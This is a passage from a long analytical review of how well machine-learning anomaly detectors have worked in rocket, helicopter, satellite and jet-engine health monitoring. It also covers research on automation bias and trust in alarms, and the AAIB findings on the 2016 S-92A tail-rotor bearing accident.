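*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Liquid-Fueled Rocket Propulsion Health Monitoring* (2010) describes a NASA study that ran four algorithms on historical data from the Space Shuttle main engine and on data from an experimental test stand at Stennis. Orca is a nearest-neighbour detector. The Inductive Monitoring System groups the training data into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster. GritBot learns rules and flags readings that break them. The fourth, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary with most of the normal data on one side.

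Together the algorithms detected nine anomalies. Different algorithms found different ones, so the team recommended using several. The hit rate can't be calculated without the total number of anomalies in the recordings.

Engineers may also disagree that such finds are anomalies. *Particle Filtering for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Anomalies in Rocket Engine Tests*, by Banerjee, Kraemer and Solano, describes an earlier NASA test of Orca and GritBot on Shuttle engine and Stennis data. The two algorithms flagged four events, including a brief divergence between two channels that normally moved together, but experts did not consider any of the four an anomaly.

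Banerjee and his co-authors built their own detector for test-stand data. It learned from nominal firings how sensor readings move together and how those relationships change after each command. It found the one known anomaly in a test recording and raised almost no false alarms. It also predicted that the anomaly would have had no further effect if the test had continued, which broadly matched the test engineers' conclusion. To limit computing time, the software used only some of the sensors, so it couldn't detect a fault that appeared only in the others.

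According to Banerjee and colleagues, a retrospective analysis found that the Inductive Monitoring System might have detected unusual temperature readings in the Shuttle Columbia's left wing well before the disaster. They also describe such systems as hyper-sensitive, so engineers might have had to pick that flag out from many harmless ones.

The 2026 propulsion studies by Engelstad and Hamato and their colleagues relied mainly on simulations, so they don't provide a service record either.

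### The helicopter trials

In 2002, engineers removed the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter after a warning of metal chips and found a large crack in the bevel pinion, one of its gears. The helicopter's HUMS had raised no alert, although some of its vibration measurements had shown trends. The chip warning was lucky, because this type of crack normally sheds no metal, but a secondary crack had released a fragment.

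The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then commissioned GE Aviation to develop a better detector, which Bristow Helicopters tried on its European fleet of AS332L Super Pumas. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the programme, which ran from 2004 to 2009 and began with 15 helicopters. The paper is based on GE's own report on how its detector performed.

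The existing HUMS used rules rather than machine learning. It reduced the vibration of each gear or shaft to a set of condition indicators, such as the strength of the vibration from meshing gear teeth, and compared them with thresholds. GE's detector used the same indicators but scored several together, usually eight, by how well the combination fitted a statistical model of the fleet. The old data contained unknown faults, so the training software removed patterns that seemed unrepresentative of normal behaviour. For each component, GE used one type of model to assess the level of the indicators and another to assess their change from that component's past values.

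GE first ran the detector on old data, including the record of the cracked pinion. The model that tracked changes gave a clear warning about 40 hours before the gearbox was removed. The crack was one of the main reasons for the project, so the developers knew about it when they built the detector. This makes the result weaker evidence than detecting an unknown crack would have been.

The first trial in service ran from May to November 2006. GE then rebuilt the models and ran a second trial from January to December 2008, this time sending Bristow a daily report of the anomalies worth investigating. The table gives the number of notices from each system, with the rate per 100 flying hours in brackets.

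| System | 2006 trial (9,951 flying hours) | 2008 trial (11,096 flying hours) |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing HUMS** | 1,381 (13.9) | 1,749 (15.8) |
| **GE's detector** | 1,484 (14.9) | 1,509 (13.6) |
| **GE's detector with a stricter threshold** | – | 587 (5.3) |

GE's detector seems to have raised about 15% fewer notices per flying hour than the existing HUMS in 2008, but this comparison isn't fair. The HUMS figure is a raw count, and a new filter could have hidden some of those alerts from the operator. Engineers also normally reset the HUMS thresholds after an investigation, so HUMS could stop alerting even though the data remained abnormal, whereas GE's detector kept flagging it. In the first trial, a few helicopters with persistent problems produced most of GE's flags.

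The stricter threshold looks more promising. GE calculated afterwards that it would have removed over 60% of the flags while still catching 14 of the 15 example cases from the second trial. But GE had selected those cases as illustrations, so the calculation doesn't show how many other useful flags the stricter threshold would have lost.

The CAA published 15 example cases from each trial. Three of the cases from the second trial date from 2007, when Bristow kept using the system between trials.

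| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| **Only GE's detector found the fault** | 6 | 1 |
| **Both systems found the fault** | 4 | 9 |
| **Only the existing HUMS found the fault** | 1 | 0 |
| **False or premature HUMS alert** | 1 | 1 (also counted under "both") |
| **False or premature flag from GE's detector** | 2 (one on the same gearbox as the HUMS alert above) | 1 |
| **Unknown cause** | 2 | 4 |

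These figures can't provide a precision or hit rate, because they don't cover all the flags or all the faults.

### What the helicopter trials confirmed

Much of the evidence for faults in the gearboxes is indirect. A case counted as a correct detection only if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings returned to normal afterwards. Bristow asked the manufacturer, Eurocopter, for strip reports, which describe what technicians find when they dismantle a component, but received none for the components it rejected during the trials.

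If readings return to normal after a part is removed, that is only weak evidence that the part was faulty. In one case, flags on a gearbox input shaft began when technicians replaced an engine and stopped when they next removed it, but nobody identified a cause. In another, an abnormally weak gear vibration rose to a normal level over about a month without explanation.

The best-supported detections were of faults in the monitoring equipment. In the first set of examples, five of the six faults that only GE's detector found were in sensors, wiring or other HUMS hardware. When Bristow moved a suspect data-processing unit to another helicopter, the flags moved with it, which confirmed that the unit was at fault. This matters because a damaged sensor can hide a mechanical fault or imitate one. In the second set, a shorted sensor cable caused some unnecessary tail-rotor maintenance.

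Engineers also confirmed some mechanical problems by inspection. They found a worn bearing mount after warnings about an input shaft, and signs that an oil-cooler fan had rubbed against its casing. In another case, the warnings stopped after technicians replaced worn bearings in the tail rotor. The existing HUMS had also raised alerts in each case, so these finds don't show that the new detector was needed.

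GE's detector missed one confirmed problem that the existing HUMS caught. Inspectors found damage to three tail-rotor bearings after the HUMS issued alerts about a single indicator. The detector's score rose but did not cross the threshold. Its training data may have contained the same problem, because a change of grease had damaged bearings on other helicopters too. The model also combined eight indicators, which may have diluted the change in one. GE later added models that used only the shaft indicators, and these clearly flagged the old recordings.

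The strongest case for earlier action concerns a left accessory gearbox, which drives equipment such as the alternator. GE's detector began flagging its oil-cooler drive continuously in March 2007, and several vibration measures started to rise in January 2008. Work on a sensor in February had no effect. The existing HUMS had given no alerts when Bristow rejected the gearbox on 13 March 2008. The readings then returned to normal. The flags probably influenced the decision, but Bristow made it a year after they began, and without a strip report it is unknown whether the gearbox would have failed.

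In another accessory gearbox, GE's detector began flagging the left hydraulic drive in October 2007, a year before the HUMS raised its first alerts, when the readings climbed again. The earlier flags apparently didn't lead the engineers to remove the gearbox any sooner. Bristow removed the main gearbox and its accessories in December 2008 because of metal contamination. The source of the metal remained unknown, so it is uncertain whether the flags were related to the contamination.

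A better detector could also prevent unnecessary removals. In April 2007, Bristow replaced an accessory gearbox after a short spike in the data triggered HUMS alerts. GE's detector had not flagged the spike, and the readings returned to normal before the removal. The CAA suggests that the gearbox might have lasted until its scheduled replacement in June. But engineers would have had to trust the lack of a flag over the HUMS alerts, and nobody inspected the gearbox to check whether that would have been safe.

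The CAA concluded that the detector was effective and practical. By 2012 AgustaWestland had licensed it for the AW139 helicopter, and Eurocopter was developing its own version.

### The tail-rotor study

The CAA's next priority was to extend this monitoring to the rotors. Its 2012 paper, *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data*, covers GE's analysis of data from a Canadian Forces Bell 412 and two Super Pumas, all of which had already had accidents or serious faults. The parts involved were a tail-rotor blade, a component of the mechanism that changes the blades' pitch, and a component of a flapping hinge, which lets a blade move as it turns.

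GE tested models based on vibration strength at multiples of the rotor's speed, and some also used the vibration's phase (timing) or trend. It compared the results with data from other helicopters and with Bristow's maintenance records.

These comparisons provide only limited evidence. An analysis after an accident can show that the data contained a warning, but not that an engineer would have noticed it among other flags and grounded the helicopter. Maintenance records can also make a detector look better than it is. If technicians replace a healthy bearing soon after a flag, the flag may seem correct unless someone recorded the condition of the removed bearing.

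### Satellites

ATHMoS has been in routine service since 2022, checking more than 1,000 channels on two German radar satellites. That is longer than GE's detector ran in its trials. Helmsauer and colleagues report that it found "all relevant anomalies" on most continuous channels in the period they analysed. They repeat the claim in their conclusion without limiting it to those channels. They also report a higher rate of false flags on discrete channels.

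Helmsauer and colleagues work for the organisation that developed ATHMoS, and they don't give the number of anomalies, misses or false flags. The claim also depends on who decides which anomalies are relevant. Engineers can report missed anomalies on an internal wiki page and discuss them in review meetings, so the developers can learn about misses that someone notices.

The operators have kept ATHMoS in service and made it available to other missions on request, which suggests they find it useful. This doesn't show how early its flags came or whether they changed any decisions. Detecting anomalies on board the spacecraft may be harder. Helmsauer and colleagues say that SESAM, a French experiment in on-board monitoring, showed how difficult it is to detect anomalies quickly in orbit.

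In EUMETSAT's search for debris impacts on its two Sentinel-3 satellites, Trollope and colleagues ran their nearest-neighbour detector on telemetry from January 2017 to March 2025. It found all five suspected minor impacts that engineers had recorded between April 2019 and June 2024, along with nine weaker candidates. In the weaker events, several attitude-control channels changed together, as in the suspected impacts, but the changes were so small that noise could hide them in any single channel.

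Nobody has confirmed what caused the nine weaker events. The detector's 14 finds could therefore include up to nine impacts that earlier reviews missed, or up to nine false detections. The original five, identified in annual performance reviews, are also only suspected impacts. The search was retrospective, so engineers couldn't have acted on its results. A future flag couldn't prevent an impact, but it could help engineers find the affected orbit and check the satellite for damage.

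### Rolls-Royce engine monitoring

Rolls-Royce has traditionally monitored airline engines with algorithms that specialists design and recalibrate by hand. *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults* (Ameri, Montana and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's move towards machine learning. The team, from Rolls-Royce and the University of Sheffield, tested a detector on more than three years of data from 138 engines in service, recorded as snapshots during stable cruise.

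A neural network first predicts an engine's temperatures, pressures and other readings from its flight conditions and the speed of one of its shafts. Subtracting these predictions from the actual readings removes most of the variation caused by altitude, speed and weather. An autoencoder then compresses the differences. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the latest compressed result and the average from the engine's previous flights.

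Comparing each engine with its own recent past keeps the software from flagging differences between engines or normal ageing. The software resets or adjusts the comparison period after maintenance. Like forecasting, the method suits faults that appear quickly but is weak on those that develop slowly.

The detector achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.988, meaning that a randomly chosen faulty snapshot would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one 98.8% of the time. The AUC relies on maintenance records to identify faults and on the assumption that all other data are normal.

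An AUC that high can still come with many false flags. A detector with that AUC could, for example, catch 94% of faulty snapshots while also flagging 5% of healthy ones. If 0.5% of snapshots were faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The AUC also doesn't measure how much warning the flags would give.

Ameri and colleagues say that the faults in their study affected fuel efficiency and maintenance costs, not safety. Their results therefore support using the detector for maintenance planning, but they aren't evidence that it would detect a dangerous engine failure.

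### Earlier flags, earlier action and prevented failures

An early flag may make no difference, as the loose temperature sensor on Sentinel-3A shows. In a later analysis, EUMETSAT's detector flagged the sensor from November 2020, 18 months before the problem became obvious to conventional monitoring on 16 May 2022. But the early readings soon fell back into the familiar seasonal range, and Trollope and colleagues believe engineers would probably have ignored the flags until that day.

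| Case | Earlier flag | Earlier action | Prevented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cracked helicopter pinion, 2002** | Yes, by about 40 hours, in later analysis | No | No; a chip warning had already led to the gearbox's removal |
| **Accessory gearbox rejected in March 2008** | Yes; the HUMS never raised an alert | Probably | Unknown |
| **Accessory gearbox removed in December 2008** | Yes, by about a year | No sign of it | Unknown |
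| **Faulty HUMS equipment** | Yes, in several cases | Probably in some cases | No evidence of a prevented mechanical failure |
| **Sentinel-3A temperature sensor** | Yes, by 18 months, in later analysis | No | No |
| **Sentinel-3 debris search** | Possibly, for nine unconfirmed events | No | No |

None of these cases shows that a learned detector prevented a failure. The CAA believes HUMS contributed significantly to a fall in helicopter accidents after its introduction in the early 1990s, but those systems used thresholds, not machine learning.

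The trials were also too short to show an effect on accidents. The two helicopter trials covered about 21,000 flying hours. If a gearbox of this type failed in flight once every 100,000 hours, the expected number of failures in the trials without the new detector would have been about 0.2, so even a perfect detector would probably not have changed the accident record.

Physical inspection could provide evidence much sooner. If engineers dismantled all the parts they removed because of a flag, and a sample of unflagged parts, they would learn how many flags were right and how many faults the detector missed. They could also estimate how soon each damaged part would have failed. The CAA calls this kind of feedback critical to developing HUMS analysis further.

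### Evidence on time saved

None of these studies reliably measures the time saved. In the second helicopter trial, GE's daily reports let Bristow's engineers concentrate on selected anomalies, and the CAA says this reduced their workload. But some of the work moved to GE, whose analysts did the initial review, and the paper doesn't give the hours either company spent.

The stricter threshold in the 2008 trial would have removed 922 flags. If each took 15 minutes to check, that would save about 230 hours over the year. The real saving would probably be smaller, because many flags came from the same persistent problems and engineers could investigate them together.

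A vendor's claim about hours saved deserves little weight unless a fair test supports it. Such a test would give two groups of similar engineers the same data, but give only one group the detector. It would count the time spent on false flags, retraining and relabelling as well as on the review itself. It would also check how many known faults each group found, because engineers could finish faster by missing faults.

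## How engineers respond to automated flags

Engineers can make four kinds of mistakes when using a detector. They can accept a false flag, for example by replacing a healthy valve, or dismiss a true one. They can miss a fault that the detector didn't flag. They can also search the data less thoroughly because they have a detector, which makes them less likely to find faults it missed.

Psychologists describe two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is following a wrong automated cue, and an error of omission is overlooking a problem because no cue appeared. Dismissing a true flag comes from too little trust, so a measure that prevents automation bias can make this error more common. An engineer who has learned to doubt every flag won't replace many healthy valves, but will also doubt the flag on a faulty one.

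### Students in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both kinds of automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. Half flew with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The other half had only the instruments, which were always right. The computer was very reliable, but it sometimes failed to report an event or recommended the wrong action.

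Students who had the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

Both groups had the same instruments in front of them, so the gap between 59% and 97% measures how much less people search when they have an aid. As a hypothetical example of a similar drop in a data review, suppose engineers working alone find 80% of faults, a detector finds 60%, and the faults it misses are no harder for the engineers than the rest. If the engineers keep searching as carefully as before, they and the detector together find 92%. If their searching declines in the same proportion as the students' did, they find only about 49% of the faults the detector missed, and the combined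 total falls to just under 80%. This is no better than the engineers did alone, and the detector also adds false alarms.

Professional pilots made errors of both kinds too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared. An engineer who writes an anomaly disposition from memory may likewise list evidence that nobody saw.

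### Compliance and reliance

People respond to an alarm system in two ways: compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which is relaxing when the system is silent. An engineer who starts an investigation because of a flag is complying, and one who skips the plots of an unflagged channel is relying.

Ideally, engineers' compliance with flags would depend only on precision, and their reliance on the absence of a flag would depend only on the share of unflagged cases that are healthy. False alarms should therefore mainly reduce compliance, because they lower precision, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they lower that share.

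*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled earlier experiments and separated people who acted on an alarm at once from those who checked other information first. People more often acted without checking when precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was higher, with a slope of 0.74. They also more often accepted silence without checking when silence more reliably meant there was no problem, with a slope of 0.89. If these slopes are in percentage points, a 10-point drop in precision goes with a drop of about 7 points in how often people act on an alarm without checking.

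In studies with simulated drones, participants handled real system failures worse when the system monitoring the drone's health raised many false alarms. When it missed many failures, they did worse at their other tasks, probably because they had to keep watching the gauges themselves. Eye tracking can test that explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where participants looked while using a monitor that was right only 60% of the time and prone to either false alarms or misses.

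Compliance and reliance aren't completely separate, however. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), misses hardly affected how people responded to alarms, but false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. People who had seen many false alarms also took more precautions when no alarm sounded, possibly because false alarms are easy to notice and make the whole system look unreliable.

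In the earlier example of mature hardware, where 1% of tests had a fault, 16% of the flags were real and 99.95% of the unflagged tests were healthy. An engineer who adjusts to those figures will doubt the flags and stop looking at the unflagged data. Both adjustments are reasonable for a typical test, but they fail on the rare test with a fault, which the detector is there to catch. Schuler's slope would put compliance with flags on the mature hardware nearly 40 points lower than on hardware where 10% of tests have a fault and 68% of flags are real, although nobody has tested whether the slope holds that far or applies to engineers.

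Engineers are likely to trust the absence of a flag more than they should, because they see few of a detector's misses. A missed fault stays hidden until it becomes obvious, which may take months, and some faults never come to light. Engineers do see nearly all of the false alarms, since checking a false flag soon shows that it was false.

### The 70% rule and why it doesn't fit telemetry

An inaccurate aid can leave people worse off than no aid at all. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon compared experiments in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They estimated that people did better without the aid when it gave the right answer in less than about 70% of cases.

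The estimate is rough. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues made it again for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management* (2012), using a more rigorous method and 12 studies. They put the crossover point at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They also found no statistically reliable link between performance and the aid's hit rate, false-alarm rate or precision.

Rein and colleagues wanted the figure because the agency was considering whether to show warnings from conflict-prediction software on air traffic controllers' main radar screen. The software predicted conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead, but controllers generally thought it gave too many false or unnecessary warnings. Whether it passed the 65% mark depended on how the analysts counted pairs of aircraft that were never going to come close. The software scored above the whole confidence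 interval if they counted a large number of these pairs as correctly not flagged, and below it if they counted none.

Anomaly detectors have the same problem. The detector in the 1% example is right in 95% of tests, far above 70%. But 9,405 of its 9,500 right answers are healthy tests it didn't flag. In the other 595 tests, it is right 95 times, or 16%. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. A vendor who quotes the 70% rule for a telemetry detector is using a number from experiments in which faults were far more common.

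*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the crossover point at around 75% reliability and reports that people may keep depending on an aid below that point, even when they would do better to ignore it.

Engineers can also underuse an accurate aid. In the experiments in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. The researchers compared the results with mathematical models of how well two sources of information can be combined. The teams of person and aid performed close to the least efficient models and much less efficiently than pairs of people working together. The researchers took this as strong evidence that people underused the aid.

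Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that on average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as dispositioning a flag does. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better, presumably because people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the software. Few of the experiments resemble an engine data review, so the finding is mainly a reason not to assume that an engineer with a detector will outperform either one alone.

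### The loose temperature sensor on Sentinel-3A

The temperature sensor that came loose on the outside of Sentinel-3A shows how ambiguous an early flag can be. Every two months the satellite turns to observe the Moon for a calibration, and each turn made the sensor's readings worse.

After the first flagged readings, in November 2020, the temperatures returned to their usual seasonal pattern. Similar deviations appeared later in 2021 and in early 2022, before the obvious change in May 2022. The readings eventually rose to values with no physical meaning.

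The flags come from a later analysis, so nobody knows what a team would have done with them in 2020. Trollope and colleagues write that it would be "disingenuous" to claim that an engineer would have understood them. They expect the team would have blamed an oversensitive tool, because the temperature appeared to return to normal.

If the team had also judged the winter readings to be ordinary ageing and added them to the training data, the detector would have classed the similar readings of late 2021 and early 2022 as normal. Its next flag would have come in May 2022, when engineers no longer needed one. Trollope and colleagues compare the case to the story of the boy who cried wolf.

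Their judgement deserves some weight because they come from the organisation that flies the satellite and know how its engineers treat such flags. It also supports their paper's argument that detectors need to raise far fewer flags for harmless novelties. The case doesn't show how many similar flags on other temperatures turned out to be ageing. If nearly all of them did, dismissing this one would have been reasonable, even though it turned out to be wrong.

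The team had 18 months, but the readings fitted both real warming from ageing and a loose sensor, and studying the same plot for longer wouldn't have shown which was right. The timing of the deviations might have distinguished them, because ageing is gradual, whereas a loose sensor should shift when the satellite turns for a calibration. Comparing the readings with those from nearby sensors could also have helped, because real warming should affect them too.

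### How far the experiments carry over

In most of these experiments, non-specialists made quick decisions, often while doing something else. In one of Schuler's experiments, 125 participants used an automated aid to look for threats in a series of images while doing a separate tracking task. They learned after each decision whether it was right. Over time, they deliberately gave up some accuracy in spotting threats to do better at tracking.

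Engineers reviewing a test usually have more time. Reviewers of the Space Shuttle main engine often had a day, and EUMETSAT's team reads most of its detector reports weekly or monthly. They can plot the data, ask a colleague or request another measurement. They rarely have to decide immediately whether to act on a flag in stored data or ignore it, so laboratory compliance rates can't predict how often engineers will accept a false flag.

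Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on inattention and bias and found that people monitor automation poorly when other manual tasks compete for their attention. The results are therefore most relevant to live monitoring, where a controller watches several screens during a flight test or a satellite pass. Trollope and colleagues consider outlier detection unsuitable for the control room at present, because controllers must not be confused by superfluous alarms.

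Engineers who review data offline also face heavy workloads, though these build up over weeks. An engineer with 60 flagged channels and a meeting the next morning has competing tasks, much as a pilot does. Trollope and colleagues decided against daily reports for most channels, partly because a steady stream of false flags could make the team lose focus.

Expertise doesn't fully protect engineers from trusting automation too much. Parasuraman and Manzey found inattention and bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Medicine is the closest comparison, because doctors are also trained professionals who interpret ambiguous evidence. In one test of a diagnostic system, doctors abandoned their own correct diagnosis for the software's wrong advice in 6% of cases. Wrong suggestions from an AI system have also made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate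 at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow them.

Adapting to a detector is in some ways harder in engineering than in the laboratory. Faults are much rarer, so an engineer may go years without seeing the detector catch anything serious. Engineers may also never find out whether there was a fault, as with the gearboxes that Bristow rejected without receiving strip reports. Schuler's participants adapted because they found out each time whether they had been wrong.

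These experiments are therefore a safer guide to the direction of the errors than to their size. False alarms probably make engineers slower to act on a flag, and a long run of reports with no flags probably makes them search less. Nobody has measured that reduction in searching among people reviewing rocket or satellite data.

### Do explanations help?

Trollope and colleagues consider it vital for engineers to see why a detector flagged something, and they are willing to use simpler detectors to make that possible. In EUMETSAT's trial, scatter plots let engineers confirm that two puzzling flags from the autoencoder were false alarms. Without the plots, the team would have had no grounds for dismissing those flags, and a habit of dismissing flags without grounds would have led it to dismiss true ones too.

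These plots explain the score, but engineers also need to know what caused the anomaly. For the loose sensor on Sentinel-3A, a plot would have accurately shown a temperature outside its previous range for the season, but ageing could have produced the same reading. An engineer who already suspected ageing could have become more confident in that wrong diagnosis.

Explanations that name a cause can also be persuasive when they are wrong, as in the espresso-machine test. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, explanations did not reliably change how well people and AI systems performed together.

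Explanations are useful when an engineer can test them. For example, an engineer can check the data in a minute to see whether the average fell while the minimum and maximum stayed the same. A claim that the heater is degrading is testable only if it comes with a prediction about some other measurement.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score indicates how likely a flag is to be real, so in principle engineers can take more care with strong flags and spend less time on weak ones. Schuler tested the idea by telling some participants how likely their aid was to be right and leaving others to learn this from experience. Those who were told adjusted their behaviour slightly faster. This suggests that such information is most useful when a detector is new to the engineers using it.

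The benefit was small, and other evidence is discouraging. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made poor use of the aid even though it gave an estimate of its certainty with every answer.

A more basic problem is that most telemetry detectors don't produce probabilities. EUMETSAT's yellow, orange and red grades show how far a reading lies from the training data. A red outlier during a known cooler shutdown may be harmless, while a real fault such as a loose sensor may at first produce readings that are only slightly unusual. To turn the score into a probability, engineers would also need to know how common faults are. Engineers who mistake a figure such as "94% anomalous" for the chance of a fault will accept too many false flags.

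### Training and instructions

There is only weak evidence that telling people the detector makes mistakes, and that they should verify its output, keeps them from relying on it too much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome inattention to automation, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

Training probably still helps, depending on what people learn from it. Wickens and Dixon included only experiments whose participants had been trained on the aid's errors or at least knew that it was imperfect, so that their expectations weren't grossly wrong. Even then, a poor enough aid made people perform worse. But Schuler's participants adjusted when they could see the results of their decisions. Engineers could get comparable experience by practising on old recordings with known outcomes, including some faults that the detector missed,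 which they rarely see in ordinary work.

Trollope and colleagues recommend narrower instruction for whoever chooses the training data. The right choice depends on the algorithm. Choosing data is easier to teach than general vigilance because the engineer has a specific decision to make, such as whether to include a warm winter in the training set.

### Accountability

Making engineers answer for their decisions may not make them check more carefully. When Mosier and colleagues made some of their pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect.

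The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they felt. Pilots who felt responsible for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other information more often and made fewer errors. But this comparison was made after the experiment and shows only a correlation. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case trying to make other pilots feel responsible would achieve little.

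In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The pilots may have shown no such effect because professionals already expect to answer for what they do.

Like the pilots, engineers are already accountable for their decisions because they sign dispositions, so another signature on a detector's report is unlikely to change much. What they are held accountable for may matter more. If managers count only the hours spent on false flags, engineers have a reason to dismiss flags quickly and no reason to look at unflagged data.

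### Fewer flags and clearer reports

EUMETSAT's main remedy is to give engineers fewer flags and present them better. Trollope and colleagues argue that a team will act on a flag like the one from November 2020 only if it has great confidence in the tool, which requires that the tool flag very few harmless novelties. This agrees with the laboratory finding that compliance rises with precision.

Each of the team's reports opens with a table of channels and the number of outliers in each, linked to the plots. The table highlights any orbit in which three or more channels were unusual at once, because the outliers may share a cause. Plots of channels without outliers stay hidden until someone opens them. During the search for debris impacts, lists of detections grew too long to read, but a graph of how many channels were unusual at each moment made the important detections stand out.

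These choices save time but steer attention away from the unflagged channels. Engineers can still unfold a plot, but the experiments suggest that fewer will. EUMETSAT hasn't published a comparison of how often its engineers found unflagged problems before and after adopting the reports, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A team can also reduce flags by retraining the detector by hand whenever nominal behaviour changes. According to Trollope and colleagues, this constant work makes the team less sensitive to outliers. Engineers who relabel harmless data week after week come to expect the next flag to be harmless too.

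### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects the decisions engineers make with the tool. Engineers may also lose the skill to work without it, and that loss may take years to become visible.

The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and the drop appeared within months.

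Engineers who review telemetry could lose skill in a similar way. At Marshall in 1991, reviewers recognised odd traces partly because they remembered earlier firings from reading hundreds of ordinary plots. Someone who opens only flagged plots sees mostly odd data and never learns what ordinary data looks like. That engineer will find it harder to recognise a false flag, and much harder to notice a fault in a plot the detector didn't flag. New engineers are at greater risk than veterans because they may never acquire the skill.

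## Cases in which automated monitoring misled or was misread

Accident investigators can reconstruct how engineers and flight crews responded to an automated warning, sometimes to the minute. The most detailed example here is a North Sea helicopter whose HUMS recorded vibration from a failing bearing the day before the pilots lost control. The system compared vibration with a fixed limit and used no machine learning.

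### The bearing on G-WNSR

On 28 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter spun out of control just above the landing deck of a gas platform. Its two pilots and nine passengers were unhurt. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes the accident in *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018).

A tail rotor stops a helicopter from spinning beneath its main rotor, and pilots steer by changing the angle of the tail rotor's blades. On the S-92A, a non-rotating hydraulic piston pushes and pulls a rotating shaft through a bearing. When the bearing failed, it twisted the piston until the piston broke, and the blade angle then changed unpredictably.

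Sikorsky had introduced a check for this bearing in 2007, after an earlier bearing degraded. The software measures vibration energy between 15 and 20 kilohertz in the tail rotor gearbox and divides it by the average of 200 earlier readings from the same helicopter. A healthy bearing gives a ratio of about 1, and the limit was 1.75. On 27 December, the ratio first crossed the limit after 6.9 hours of operation. It peaked at just over 17 in the last hour of the day's flying.

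That evening, a licensed engineer in Aberdeen loaded the data onto the ground computer. The main HUMS software showed all results as green, but the bearing ratio was in separate tools that plotted it without flagging high readings, so the engineer had to spot them by eye. The graph covered 82 days, and the two highest readings fell within the last 0.05% of its width, where they were hardly visible. The software had also extended the vertical scale to fit them, which moved the red limit line from near the top of the graph to near the bottom.

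The engineer noticed the line and suspected a high reading. He and a colleague tried several times to zoom in but failed. They saw no peak, concluded that there wasn't one and blamed a software glitch. The AAIB found that dragging the mouse up and to the right zoomed in on graphs in the main software but zoomed out in the separate tools. Only the method in the manual, dragging down and to the right, worked in both.

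The first engineer was still uneasy and meant to tell his supervisor before releasing the helicopter, but he forgot. Earlier in the shift, the police had called him home about an attempted break-in, and he then became absorbed in checking the maintenance work. He completed the paperwork at about 23:45. No work remained for the night shift, so there was no handover conversation to remind him.

| Time on 28 December | Event |
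|---|---|
| **07:22** | G-WNSR leaves Aberdeen |
| **07:22–08:20** | The last nine of 12 HUMS readings exceed the limit on the way to the Elgin platform, but the pilots have no display of them |
| **08:42** | The helicopter swings 45 degrees to the right on take-off; the pilots land, try again and blame the wind |
| **08:48** | The pilots lose control about four feet above the West Franklin platform, and the helicopter turns through 187 degrees |
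| **13:11** | The company's HUMS specialists in Norway, who have found the previous day's high readings, contact Aberdeen |

According to the AAIB, the company would have replaced the bearing before the flight if its engineers had identified the high readings. If the pilots had lost control earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have fallen into the sea.

The loose sensor on Sentinel-3A produced ambiguous readings, but these readings were nearly ten times the limit. A line of text giving the ratio and the limit would probably have been enough. Since 2015, Sikorsky had been trying out newer software that listed every high reading on its opening page. The company didn't release the maintenance manual changes operators needed to adopt the software until March 2017.

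After the accident, the company required a second licensed engineer to check each helicopter before release. But two engineers had already looked at this graph, and the AAIB concludes that they reinforced each other's explanation. A second check is more useful if the second engineer examines the data before hearing the first one's theory.

Other operators' problems with the bearing had also led to inspections that didn't include G-WNSR. In November 2016, after another S-92A lost tail-rotor control, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered checks on recently installed assemblies, according to AIN's *UK S-92 Accident Investigators Recommend Real-time HUMS*. Sikorsky's inspection covered bearings with less than 80 hours of use since overhaul, and G-WNSR's had about 350.

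### Four hours of warning

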